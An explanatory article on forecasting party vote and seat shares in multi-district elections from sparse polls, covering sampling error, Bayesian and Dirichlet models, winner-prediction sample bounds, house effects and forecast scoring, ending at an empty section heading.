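# Forecasting votes and seats in multi-party, multi-district elections from few polls

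## What has to be forecast, and why are a few polls so little to go on?

Forecasting a parliamentary election means estimating both the votes each party will receive and the seats it will win. The seats decide who can govern. Most forecasters start from opinion polls, in which a sample of people report how they intend to vote. A poll of ordinary size measures a party's national support to within a few percentage points. But many parliaments fill their seats district by district, and the same poll contains almost no information about any one district.

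### Districts, votes and seats

A district is an area that elects its own member or members of parliament. The British call it a constituency or a seat, and Canadians call it a riding. In Britain, Canada, the United States and India, each parliamentary district generally elects one member by the plurality rule, also known as first past the post. Every voter picks one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with or without a majority. Wilson (2015) notes in *Predicting FPP elections* that the winner of a contest between m candidates needs at least 1/m of the vote, which is half with two candidates but only a fifth with five. At the British general election of July 2024, 96 of the 650 winners took more than half the vote in their district, according to Who Runs Britain's *The election*. In Norfolk South West, the Labour candidate unseated Liz Truss, a former prime minister, with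 26.7% of the vote to her 25.3%.

A party's vote share is its fraction of all votes cast, and its seat share is its fraction of all seats. The two can differ widely under the plurality rule. The figures below come from the UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. The vote shares are fractions of the votes for party candidates, and the seat shares are fractions of the 632 districts in England, Scotland and Wales.

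| Party | Vote share | Districts won | Seat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 35.4% | 411 | 65.0% |
| Conservative | 24.9% | 121 | 19.1% |
| Reform UK | 15.0% | 5 | 0.8% |
| Liberal Democrat | 12.8% | 72 | 11.4% |

In the UK's 2024 general election, Reform UK received almost 600,000 more votes than the Liberal Democrats but won 67 fewer seats. Under first-past-the-post, a smaller party wins only where its supporters are concentrated, and finishing third in several hundred districts does not win it any seats.

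Other countries use proportional lists, where voters choose a party and a formula divides each district's several seats roughly in proportion to the votes. Scotland mixes the two systems for its own parliament. Voters elect 73 members by the plurality rule and use a second vote, for a party in their region, to fill 56 more seats, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Lists narrow the gap between votes and seats, so the difficulty of forecasting from polls is easiest to see under the plurality rule.

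### From polls to seats

A forecaster must convert polls into national vote shares, national shares into district shares, and district shares into seats. Under the plurality rule, the last step only requires counting, because the votes in each district determine who won it. Estimating national shares from polls is harder, since polls differ from one another and opinion can change before election day, but the polls at least measure the quantity the forecaster wants to estimate.

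Wilson observes that a forecaster could have a perfectly accurate national poll and still not know what is happening in each district. To estimate district results from national polls, forecasters have traditionally assumed uniform swing, meaning that a party gains or loses the same number of percentage points everywhere.

Forecasters divide the work in different ways, as three methods built for the 2015 British election show. Ford, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *From Polls to Votes to Seats*, used the first two of their three stages to forecast the national vote. They adjusted and combined different companies' polls, then forecast how support would change before election day. The third stage covered districts and seats together. Fisher, in *Piecing it all together and forecasting who governs*, also began by averaging the polls, but went beyond seats to consider which parties could together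 command a majority. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, in *Combining national and constituency polling for forecasting*, modelled national and district opinion separately, then shifted the district estimates until they added up to the national forecast.

### Three respondents per district

Typical political polls are based on 1,000 to 2,000 responses, according to the news site Swissinfo. Spread over Britain's 632 mainland districts, 2,000 responses would average about three per district.

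The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population it comes from. For a party with true support p and a sample of n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 30%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for a sample of 2,000 people, but about 26 points for a sample of 3, nearly as large as the support the pollster is trying to measure.

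With three respondents in a district, a party's share of the sample can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. If the party's true share is 30%, the chance that none of the three supports it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A forecaster who relied on these answers alone would therefore estimate the party's support at zero in about a third of the districts where it has 30%. Some districts will also have fewer than three respondents. If the districts are of equal size and the sample is random, about 27 of the 632 will have none.

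More polls reduce the error only slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ten polls of 2,000 people each give about 32 respondents per district and a standard error of 8 points, which is still too large for any close contest. Polling each of the 650 British districts properly would mean questioning more than half a million people. Chris Hanretty, a political scientist who has forecast several British elections, judges in *An introduction to multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating constituency opinion* that this is probably beyond any private organisation.

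Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the number of districts. Hanretty gives the example of Lax and Phillips, who merged four national surveys into one of 6,458 people. That makes about 130 respondents for each of the 50 US states, enough to make splitting the sample by state plausible. For the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, it makes only about 15 each, and splitting is hopeless. Hanretty also objects, regardless of sample size, that a sample representative of the nation need not be representative of each district. The respondents from one district may happen to be mostly pensioners, even if the national sample has the right number of pensioners.

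A survey is sparse if it has too few respondents per district to estimate each district separately, and nearly every national poll is sparse. Some polls cover a single district, but their sponsors usually choose districts where they expect a close result. Hanretty and colleagues found 187 such polls for the 2015 election, 169 of them commissioned by the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft. The data from these polls and from the district portions of national samples were on average 68 days old. A more recent remedy for sparseness is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which predicts votes by type of voter and adds up the predictions by district. Researchers have used it with as few as 13 to 19 respondents per district.

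### Twenty-five voters in five districts

Even if the polls gave the exact national vote shares, the number of seats each party wins would still be uncertain. Adway Mitra and Palash Dey, of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, give a small example in *Evaluating District-based Election Surveys with Synthetic Dirichlet Likelihood* (2023). Party A has 15 supporters and party B has 10, spread over five districts of five voters each. The table shows how many of A's supporters live in each district under three arrangements.

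| Where A's supporters live | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5–0 |
| Apart from B's supporters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3–2 |
| Packed into two districts | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2–3 |

Party A has 60% of the vote in each of three examples. It wins all the seats in the first, wins three in the second, and loses the election to a party with 40% of the vote in the third. In the third example, A gets ten votes in each of two districts where six would have been enough, and narrowly loses two of the others.

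National vote shares limit the possible seat counts but do not determine them. Party A must win at least two districts, because taking every vote in one district and narrowly losing the other four would use only 13 of its 15 supporters. The remaining outcomes are not equally likely. If someone dealt the 25 voters into the five districts at random, A would have about a 47% chance of winning 4–1, about the same chance of winning 3–2, a 3% chance of winning 5–0 and a 3.5% chance of losing 2–3.

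People of similar income, religion or language tend to live near one another, so when parties appeal to such groups, their support clusters too. Mitra and Dey simulated elections with a million voters and 100 districts, and varied how strongly support clustered. In two of these elections, which differed in their degree of clustering, three parties received 35%, 33% and 32% of the vote. They won 36, 36 and 28 seats in one election, but 71, 27 and 2 in the other. The weaker the clustering, the more each district resembles the country as a whole, and a party with a slight national lead then has a slight lead in almost every district.

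On the eve of Quebec's provincial election in October 2026, Laberge (2026), in *Christine Fréchette admet que le mode de scrutin risque de désavantager la CAQ*, reported a projection by the forecasting site Qc125 that the governing party, the Coalition Avenir Québec, might lose every seat with about 16% of the vote. The party won a little over 13% and lost every seat. Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, won nine seats with about 12% (Planète 100.3, *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois*, 2026).

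### Probabilities for every outcome

The same polls are compatible with many results, so a single predicted result leaves out most of what the forecaster knows. A probability distribution instead gives each possible outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The four probabilities for the 25 voters, from 5–0 down to 2–3, are one example. Published forecasts often reduce the distribution to a range. In late August 2026, 338Canada's *Parti Québécois* (2026) put the party at 28.7% of the Quebec vote, give or take 3.5 points, and at 48 seats, with a range from 29 to 69. A majority required 64 seats, so the range included both a heavy defeat and sole control of the government.

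To get such a distribution, a forecaster usually starts with a prior, the probabilities that seem reasonable before any poll comes in. The prior may rest on past elections or the state of the economy. The forecaster then uses Bayes's rule to update the prior to a posterior distribution, the probabilities of the possible outcomes given the polls. This means multiplying the prior probability of each outcome by the chance of seeing those poll answers if that outcome were true, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

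A district with three respondents illustrates the rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks a party's support there is 20%, 30% or 40%, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and two of the three respondents back the party. The chance of that result is 9.6% if support is 20%, 18.9% if it is 30% and 28.8% if it is 40%. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 12.6%, 49.6% and 37.8%. The forecaster's average estimate moves from 30% to 32.5%, although 67% of the respondents back the party. Three answers are weak evidence, so the estimate still depends mostly on the prior. If 800 of 2,000 respondents had backed the party, the forecaster would be almost certain that support was 40%, whichever of the three levels the prior had favoured.

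A whole parliament has too many possible outcomes to list and multiply out by hand, so forecasters simulate elections. The computer draws a set of national vote shares at random from the posterior distribution, draws district results that fit them, counts the winners and stores the seats. It repeats this thousands of times, and forecasters use the fraction of simulated elections in which an event occurred as its probability. Hanretty and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations on the morning of the 2015 election. These gave the Conservatives a 63.2% probability of being the largest party, but none gave them the majority they won that day. More simulations would not have helped, because the polls were further off than the model allowed for.

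A simulation cannot draw each party's vote share independently, because the shares must add up to 100%. If it drew five parties' shares separately, it would soon produce an election in which they added up to, say, 104%. Hanretty and colleagues avoid this by giving each party a positive weight and dividing it by the sum of all the weights. If one party's weight rises, the sum rises with it and every other party's share falls.

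The link between the shares also makes a lead less certain. If two parties are at 30% and 28% in a random poll of 2,000 people, the standard error of the 2-point lead is 1.7 points. It would be 1.4 points if the errors in the two shares were independent. The standard error is larger because a sample with too many supporters of one party tends to have too few of the other, and both errors shift the lead in the same direction.

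## Why is predicting the winner not enough?

Computer scientists have worked out how many votes a pollster must sample to name the winner of an election with a chosen degree of certainty. Their guarantees hold for any pattern of votes, as long as the race is not too close, but they cover only who comes first. A forecast of a parliament must also include the winner's lead and the winner of each district, and judging such a forecast takes several scores.

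### The winner of a single district

The guarantees depend on the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that must change for the winner to lose first place. Under the plurality rule, the margin is about half the winner's lead, because each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. If one candidate has 5,500 votes and the other has 4,500, moving 500 votes produces a tie.

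Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, asked how many votes a pollster must sample if the margin is at least a fraction ε of all votes and the pollster accepts a probability δ of naming the wrong winner. Without a minimum margin the question has a trivial answer. If a single vote could change the winner, the pollster would have to count every vote, since a sample might miss the decisive one. For the plurality rule, Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, give a sufficient sample size with explicit constants:

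(3/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 1,200 × 3.69, or about 4,400 votes. If the winner leads by at least 10 percentage points, 4,400 randomly drawn votes will identify the winner with at least 95% probability.

The formula does not depend on the number of voters or candidates, so 4,400 votes are enough for a small town or a large country. The leader is at least 2ε ahead, so the pollster only has to estimate every candidate's share to within ε. Extra candidates do not raise the worst-case bound on the chance of a large error. Each candidate's bound is much lower when their share is small, and since the shares add up to 100%, the sum of the bounds is greatest when one candidate has all the votes.

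The margin ε affects the required sample far more than the accepted risk δ does. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the sample from 4,400 to 6,400, whereas lowering ε from 5% to 1% raises it to about 111,000. The formula overstates the sample needed in practice. With two candidates at 55% and 45%, about 270 votes would give the right winner 95% of the time. But any method needs a sample that grows as 1/ε² to distinguish a candidate slightly above half from one slightly below.

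### The winner of a parliament

In an election with many districts, the algorithms treat the party that wins the most districts as the winner. The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes, anywhere in the country, that must change for that party to lose first place. It can be much smaller than the national lead suggests, because changing a few votes in the closest districts may be enough.

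Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, calculated a similar margin for the 2015 state election in New South Wales. Voters there rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those ballots on to the voters' next choices, until one candidate remains. The Liberal-National coalition led Labor by 46% to 34% in first preferences and won 54 of the 93 districts. Yet changing 10,398 votes in eight districts, 0.23% of the 4.56 million cast, would have removed its majority. (The paper's introduction gives less than 0.1%, which does not fit its own totals.) The final-round margin in a single district can also overstate how safe the winner was. In Lismore, the winner was safe by 1,173 votes in the final round, but 209 changed votes would have altered an earlier elimination and elected someone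 else.

Dey and colleagues extended winner prediction to districts with a two-stage method:

1. Draw (1024/(3ε²)) · ln(4/δ) districts at random, allowing repeats.
2. In each of them, draw (192/ε²) · ln(64/ε) votes at random and note which party leads.
3. Name the party that leads in the most drawn districts.

The method works because a large margin in votes implies a large lead in districts. If the winner led by only a few districts, changing a small number of votes in a few of the smallest districts could unseat it. With a margin of at least ε, the winner must lead every rival by at least ε/3 of the districts.

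The sampled votes will still give the wrong winner in some close districts, but these mistakes do little harm. If the apparent winner of a district really trails by at most ε/4 of its votes, the mistake is no worse than changing a fraction ε/4 of those votes. Even if this happened in every district, the changes would amount to only a quarter of the margin, so the same party would still come first. The chance of a worse mistake is at most ε/32 per district, so such mistakes are rare when there are many districts.

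Each district now counts as one vote in a plurality election whose margin is also of order ε. By the single-district formula, predicting the winner requires sampling about 1/ε² districts. Finding the leader in each takes about 1/ε² votes, so the total sample is of order 1/ε⁴ votes, and halving ε multiplies it by roughly 16.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 600,000 district draws with about 550,000 votes in each, or some 330 billion votes in total, around forty times the world's population. One step of the proof also requires at least (96/ε) · ln(4/δ) districts, about 8,400, which is 13 times as many as the House of Commons has. Nobody could use the method to plan a real poll, but the formulas are useful for showing how quickly the required sample grows as the margin shrinks.

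Dey and colleagues also proved that this design cannot do much better. If the pollster fixes the number of districts and the number of votes per district in advance, both must be at least of order 1/ε².

### From 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε²

De, Kar and Sanyal (2026), in *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections*, dropped the fixed design and needed about 1/ε² votes, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is nearly as few as a single district requires. The idea is easiest to see in two-party elections with equal districts. In each election in the table, changing 1% of all votes would tie the parties in the number of districts won. The sample sizes leave out constants and logarithms.

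| Districts the winner takes | Result in each of them | Districts to sample | Votes in each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100–0 | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 60–40 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 52–48 | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

A winning party that leads by only a few districts must win its districts by large majorities, or the overall margin would be smaller than 1%. A pollster who decides in advance how many districts to poll and how many votes to sample in each has to prepare for every case, which takes 2,500 votes in each of 2,500 districts, or 6.25 million in total. A pollster who already knew which case applied would need only 10,000.

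De and colleagues prove that a similar trade-off holds in every two-party election with enough districts. For some fraction α, the winner takes at least ½ + α of the districts by a margin of at least roughly ε/α of an average district's votes. The proof ranks the districts that would have to flip for the winner to lose, from the one needing the most changed votes to the one needing the fewest. If the i-th district always needed fewer than a small multiple of εN/i changed votes, where N is the number of voters, the total would grow like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, too slowly to reach the margin εN. At least one district must therefore need more than this, and every district ranked above it needs at least as many changed votes as it does.

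The pollster does not know α, so the method tries ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For each guess, the pollster samples about 1/α² districts and about (α/ε)² votes in each, so the total is about 1/ε² votes whatever the guess. A wrong guess requires some extra interviews but rarely produces a wrong winner, because the method stops only when enough districts show a lead too large to be due to chance. The pollster does not need to know ε either, and can start with a large value and halve it until the result is clear.

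With two parties, districts of any size and an unknown margin, the best method in the 2022 paper needed about 1/ε⁶ votes. The new method needs fewer because it sorts districts into classes by population. In a district eight times the average size, the same number of decisive votes is one-eighth as large a share of the total, so the pollster needs 64 times as many respondents to detect it. But at most an eighth of all districts can be that large. The pollster can therefore accept an error eight times as large in the proportion of them that each party wins and sample 1/64 as many districts, which offsets the extra respondents in each.

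Predicting the winner is harder with three or more parties. A party can come first among three with little more than a third of the districts, so the pollster has to compare it with each rival. De and colleagues count the districts that party W would win even if a few votes changed, and the districts that rival C either wins or could win if a few votes changed. If the first count is larger, W must have won more districts than C. The estimates must be reliable for all parties at once, so the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of parties. It is not known whether this extra factor is necessary.

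The difficult part was proving that the comparison succeeds whenever W really came first. A rival can catch up by taking districts from W or from other parties, and it also benefits when another party takes a district from W. The combination that requires the fewest changed votes may mix these. In New South Wales, the coalition led Labor by 54 districts to 34. Based on Blom and colleagues' calculated district margins, Labor could have drawn level at 44 each by taking the coalition's ten closest districts, which would have required 16,349 changed votes. Taking nine districts from the coalition and two from the Greens would have tied them at 45 each and required 16,204 changed votes.

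The constants are still far too large for fieldwork. In a parliament of 650 districts, even the coarsest pass estimates fractions of districts to within 1/256, which takes on the order of 65,000 draws.

### What the winner's name leaves out

The party that wins the most districts may not have a majority of seats. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026), a study of how few changed votes could shift seats between parties, uses elections from Poland, Portugal and Argentina. No party won a majority of seats in any of them. When no party has a majority, who governs depends on which parties can reach one together, so a forecaster needs probabilities for their combined seats.

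Predicting the winner also leaves out the size of the lead. Forecasts of the 2024 British election all got the winner right, but their totals for Labour ranged from 418 to 516 seats. Mitra and Dey wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier sampling study that predicted how many districts each party would win. Dey and colleagues did show how to estimate the margin of victory of a two-party election to within εN votes, from a sample of order 1/ε⁶. But that margin is measured in votes, and a few thousand votes can be enough to overturn a large lead in seats.

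The algorithms also don't forecast individual districts. They sample only some districts and tolerate mistakes in the close ones, where a forecast is most useful.

These guarantees are impractical for close elections. In New South Wales, the coalition was 16,204 votes away from a tie, or 0.36% of the total. At a margin that small, 1/ε² is about 79,000 votes before multiplying by any constants, and 1/ε⁴ is over six billion. The pollster also cannot tell beforehand whether the margin is large enough. De and colleagues' method handles this by sampling until the lead is clear and counting every vote if it never becomes clear, but before election day there are no votes to count.

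The guarantees also assume random sampling, whereas real pollsters reach some people more easily than others. Dey and colleagues allow the chance of drawing a voter from any group to differ slightly from that group's true share, by at most γ. In a single district, this reduces the usable margin from ε to ε − γ. With ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the required sample rises from 4,400 to about 12,300. If γ is as large as ε, the guarantee disappears, because the skewed sample may favour the wrong candidate however many people answer.

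Across many districts, the tolerance is much smaller. The formula for the number of districts now has (3ε − 32γ)² in its denominator, and the guarantee holds only if γ is below 3ε/32. For ε = 0.05, that limit is less than half a percentage point, and it applies to both the choice of districts and the choice of voters within them. This covers minor flaws in a nearly random sample, but not a poll that overstates a party by two points everywhere.

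### Scoring a full forecast

A full forecast contains seat totals, district vote shares and probabilities, and each needs its own score. An invented election with four districts shows how the scores work. Each entry gives the percentages for parties A, B and C.

| District | Result | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45–35–20 | 44–36–20 | 55–28–17 |
| 2 | 39–41–20 | 41–39–20 | 33–50–17 |
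| 3 | 30–33–37 | 30–34–36 | 36–35–29 |
| 4 | 41–39–20 | 39–41–20 | 50–33–17 |

Party A wins two districts, B wins one and C wins one. Both forecasts correctly predict that A will be the largest party, but Forecast Y gives A three of the four districts, a majority it does not win.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) of seat totals measures a typical miss per party. For K parties, it is

√( Σ (forecast seats − seats won)² / K ).

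Forecast X gets the seat totals right, at 2–1–1, so its RMSE is 0. Forecast Y predicts 3–1–0, so its RMSE is √((1 + 0 + 1)/3), or 0.82 seats. Squaring the misses gives large ones more weight. In a bigger parliament with four parties, missing only two parties' totals by 20 seats each gives an RMSE of 14.1, while missing all four by 10 each gives 10, although the misses add up to 40 seats in both cases.

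The number of parties and the method of computing seat totals both affect comparisons between forecasters. If a fourth party contests the invented election and, as forecast, wins nothing, Y's RMSE falls to 0.71 even though the forecast is no better. Some forecasters compute a party's seat total by counting the districts where it leads, while others add up its probabilities of winning each district, which can give fractions of a seat.

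The share of districts called correctly is

(districts where the forecast leader won) / (all districts).

Forecast X calls two of the four districts correctly, or 50%. It wrongly gives district 2 to A and district 4 to B, and these mistakes cancel out in the seat totals. Forecast Y calls three correctly, or 75%. Safe districts inflate the percentage called correctly. If 500 of 650 districts stay with the same party, a forecaster who predicts no change anywhere calls 77% correctly.

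The RMSE of district vote shares applies the first formula to every party in every district. With D districts, it is

√( Σ (forecast share − actual share)² / (K × D) ).

Forecast X has an error of 1.3 percentage points and Forecast Y has an error of 6.5, yet Y predicts more winners correctly. In district 2, X misses B's share by 2 points and picks the wrong party, while Y misses it by 9 points and picks the right one. An error changes the predicted winner only if it puts the wrong party ahead, regardless of its size.

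None of these scores takes account of how confident the forecaster was. The multi-class Brier score does, by comparing each party's probability of winning a district with what happened:

Σ (probability − outcome)² / D.

The sum runs over all parties in all districts, and the outcome is 1 for the party that won the district and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that is certain of the wrong winner in every district scores 2.

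Suppose Forecast X gives A a 100% chance in district 1. In each other district, it gives the leading party 85% and the runner-up 15%. In district 2, where X favoured A but B won, this adds 0.85² + (0.15 − 1)², or 1.445, to its total. Forecast Y gives A 98% in district 1. In districts 2 and 4, it gives its leader 90% and the runner-up 10%. In district 3, it gives A 45%, B 40% and C 15%, so C's victory there adds 0.45² + 0.40² + (0.15 − 1)², or 1.085. Averaged over the four districts, X scores 0.73 and Y scores 0.28. A forecaster who knew nothing about the parties and gave each a one-third chance everywhere would have scored 0.67, which is better than X.

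Interval coverage tests the ranges that forecasters publish:

(intervals that contain the result) / (all intervals).

Over many elections, 90% intervals should contain the result about 90% of the time. Suppose Forecast X's 90% intervals for vote shares extend 1.5 points either side of the estimate, and Forecast Y's extend 10 points. X's intervals contain 8 of the 12 actual shares, or 67%, while Y's contain all 12. X's intervals look too narrow, but one election is weak evidence. The 12 intervals are not independent tests, because the shares in a district add up to 100% and a single national polling error can shift the estimates in every district. A forecaster can guarantee full coverage by giving every party a range from 0 to 100%, so coverage means little unless the width of the intervals is known.

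| Score | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of seat totals | 0 | 0.82 |
| Districts called correctly | 50% | 75% |
| RMSE of district vote shares, in points | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 67% | 100% |

Which forecast was better depends on what someone wanted to know. Forecast X would have been useful to a reader who wanted to know whether A would win a majority. But a party deciding where to send its volunteers would have done better with Forecast Y, because X gave the wrong party a high chance of winning in both of the closest districts.

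## How are a few polls combined into a distribution of national vote shares?

A forecaster can turn a single poll into a full posterior distribution by adding a few numbers. Combining several polls is harder because different firms conduct them on different days and the polls share some errors. Forecasting models therefore include terms for each firm's habits, for changes in opinion and for errors that all the polls share.

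### One poll

Suppose a firm questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters, of whom 380 support party A, 310 support B, 190 support C and 120 support D. Let a, b, c and d be the parties' true shares. If each respondent independently supports A with probability a, B with probability b and so on, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. The probability of these particular counts is proportional to

a³⁸⁰ · b³¹⁰ · c¹⁹⁰ · d¹²⁰

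A convenient prior is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has a positive parameter for each party. With parameters k, l, m and n, its density is proportional to

aᵏ⁻¹ · bˡ⁻¹ · cᵐ⁻¹ · dⁿ⁻¹

Bayes's rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters k + 380, l + 310, m + 190 and n + 120.

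A flat prior sets all four parameters to 1, which makes every set of shares equally likely before the poll. The posterior parameters are then 381, 311, 191 and 121, which sum to 1,004. A party's mean share is its parameter divided by the sum, so A's is 381/1,004, or 37.9%. The standard error is √(0.379 × 0.621/1,005), or 1.5 points.

As before, the probability of an event is the fraction of random draws in which it occurs. For each draw, the computer samples a weight for each party from a gamma distribution with that party's parameter, then divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get the vote shares. Party A is ahead in about 99.6% of draws. A has a 9% chance of exceeding 40% of the vote, and B and C together have a 50% chance of exceeding half. With 10,000 draws, the simulation adds a standard error of at most half a percentage point to any of these probabilities.

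The 99.6% figure assumes that the sample is random, that respondents answer truthfully and that nobody changes their mind before election day. A's lead is 7 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If other errors in the lead had a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability would fall to about 89%.

The prior hardly matters with 1,000 respondents, because a flat prior has the same effect as adding one supporter for each party, and a prior with all parameters at ½ adds only half a supporter per party.

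*KOALA* (Bauer, Bender and colleagues, 2018) used the ½ prior for German national polls. German polling firms usually publish rounded percentages, so before each draw the researchers added a random amount of up to half a point to each party's share and rescaled the total to 100%. Before the 2017 election, they estimated the probability that the far-right AfD would come third. It was 1.2% in June, when the AfD was 1.9 points behind the Left party, and 96.8% shortly before the election, when the AfD led its nearest rivals by 1.7 points. The researchers call these figures a "now-cast" because they describe an election held at the time of the polls and leave out later changes in opinion.

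### Several firms

If several polls were independent random samples from the same week, a forecaster could simply add up their counts. Bauer and colleagues take each firm's latest poll from the past 14 days, but they found that German polls are correlated and therefore count for less than their total number of respondents. For two polls with n₁ and n₂ respondents and correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

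(n₁ + n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂ + 2ρ√(n₁n₂))

The paper's definition inverts the ratio, but this version reproduces its example. Bauer and colleagues set the correlation ρ to 0.5, so polls of 1,500 and 2,000 people count as 2,341 respondents instead of 3,500. At that correlation, any number of equally large polls counts as less than two independent polls of the same size, so seven polls of 2,000 people count as 3,500 respondents.

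The estimate of ρ comes from 20 surveys by the firms Emnid and Forsa, whose results differed by less than independent random samples should. This evidence is indirect because firms weight their samples, which can reduce the random variation in each poll, so their results could agree closely even if their errors were unrelated. The method also cannot detect a bias that both firms share, because the bias disappears when one result is subtracted from the other.

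A polling firm may have a house effect, meaning that it consistently overstates a party's support because of how it recruits respondents, words its questions or weights the answers. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2016) studies 157 polls from the last 30 days before five Spanish elections between 1996 and 2011. It divides each poll's error into a house effect that stays the same across elections, an error common to all firms in one election, a trend as election day approaches, and random noise. Sigma Dos, which polls mostly for the right-leaning newspaper El Mundo, overstated the conservative Popular Party. Invymark, the pollster of the left-leaning television channel La Sexta, overstated the Socialists.

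During a campaign, a forecaster can only compare polling firms with one another. Suppose three firms regularly put a party at 32%, 30% and 28%. If their house effects average zero, the party's support is 30% and the effects are +2, 0 and −2 points. If its support is actually 27%, the effects are +5, +3 and +1 points. The polls are the same in both cases, so the forecaster needs an election result to tell which is right.

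### Changing opinion

A 14-day window gives full weight to a poll from 13 days ago and none to one from 15 days ago. A random walk, in which support changes by a small random amount each day, reduces the weight gradually. The uncertainty it adds to a poll grows with the square root of the poll's age.

Suppose a party's support moves randomly by about 0.5 points a day, and two polls, one new and one 16 days old, each have a standard error of 1.5 points. Support has typically moved 2 points since the old poll, which raises that poll's error as a measure of current opinion to √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. The best weighted average gives the new poll 74% of the weight and the old one 26%, and has a standard error of 1.3 points.

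A random walk in percentages could take a small party below zero, and the shares would not stay at 100% in total. Modellers avoid both problems by using log-ratios. They choose one party as a baseline, divide every other party's share by the baseline party's share, and take the logarithm. With D as the baseline, the log-ratios in the four-party poll are

- A: ln(38/12) = 1.15
- B: ln(31/12) = 0.95
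- C: ln(19/12) = 0.46

A log-ratio can be any number, positive or negative, so the walk needs no bounds. To recover the shares, the forecaster takes the exponential of each log-ratio, gives D the value 1, and divides each value by their sum. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one.

If A's log-ratio rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, A's share rises from 38% to 40.4%, while B falls from 31% to 29.8%, C from 19% to 18.3% and D from 12% to 11.5%. The other parties lose in proportion to their size. But voters may move mainly between two similar parties, so models usually allow the daily steps of different parties to be correlated.

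Log-ratios cannot represent a party with no votes, since zero has no logarithm. This seldom matters nationally, but many parties are absent from some local elections. In *Electoral Intelligence*, Qi, Iacus and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of model for Swedish municipal elections. It uses no polls and separately estimates the probability that a party is effectively absent from a municipality.

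### Walking back from election day

Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Elections in Multiparty Systems*, combined these elements with a forecast based on "fundamentals", meaning past results and political conditions. Each poll's counts follow a multinomial distribution, and two equations link the polls to election day:

log-ratio in a firm's poll = true log-ratio that day + house effect

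true log-ratio today = true log-ratio tomorrow + random step

House effects add up to zero across the parties for each firm, and across the firms for each party. The model therefore assumes that the polling industry as a whole is unbiased.

The second equation runs backward in time. A backward walk is mathematically equivalent to a forward one, but it lets the forecaster place the prior on election day, the day the fundamentals forecast is for. The polls then move the estimate away from that prior. If the fundamentals forecast has a standard error of 4 points, and the polls and daily changes are as in the earlier example, a single poll would get 29% of the weight in the election-day forecast if taken 148 days before the election and 85% if taken two days before.

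The fundamentals forecast for Germany comes from a Dirichlet regression, which predicts all parties' shares together so that they add up to 100%. *Supplementary Material for “The Zweitstimme Model”* by Gschwend, Müller and colleagues lists three predictors of a party's share: its share at the previous election, its average in polls taken 230 to 200 days before the vote, and whether it holds the chancellorship. Stoetzer and colleagues estimate the regression and the poll model together, so the uncertainty in the regression carries into the final forecast.

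They tested the model on the September 2017 German election. An older version had run publicly during the campaign. The table shows the paper's forecast from two days before the vote. Each range should contain the result with probability 5/6.

| Party | Forecast, % | 5/6 range | Result, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 36.2 | 30.7–41.5 | 32.9 |
| SPD (social democratic) | 22.1 | 19.8–24.2 | 20.5 |
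| AfD (far right) | 9.8 | 7.4–12.5 | 12.6 |
| FDP (liberal) | 9.2 | 7.2–11.4 | 10.7 |
| Left | 9.2 | 7.2–11.4 | 9.2 |
| Greens | 7.8 | 5.9–9.6 | 8.9 |
| Others | 5.7 | 3.8–7.8 | 5.0 |

The RMSE was 1.88 points. Six of the seven ranges contained the result, about as many as expected, and the AfD finished just above its range. The model gave the AfD a 43% chance of coming third, more than any other small party, and it did come third.

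For the SPD, the polls corrected a poor prior, but slowly. The fundamentals alone put the party at 30.1%, almost ten points too high, and the polls brought the final forecast down to 22.1%. Between 116 and 36 days before the election, the prior kept the SPD forecast above the party's falling poll numbers, and a simple monthly poll average was more accurate. For the CDU/CSU, the prior improved the forecast over the same period.

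The second test was New Zealand's 2017 election, where the model predicted Labour's large gains and which parties would be able to bargain over a government. In both countries it was more accurate than the fundamentals alone. This is easy to achieve just before an election, when the polls already contain most of the available information. The fundamentals can also be badly wrong. Gschwend and colleagues report that the 2021 regression predicted 34% for the CDU/CSU and 14% for the SPD (range 9% to 19%). The SPD won that election with 25.7%, and the CDU/CSU received 24.1%.

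### An error common to all polls

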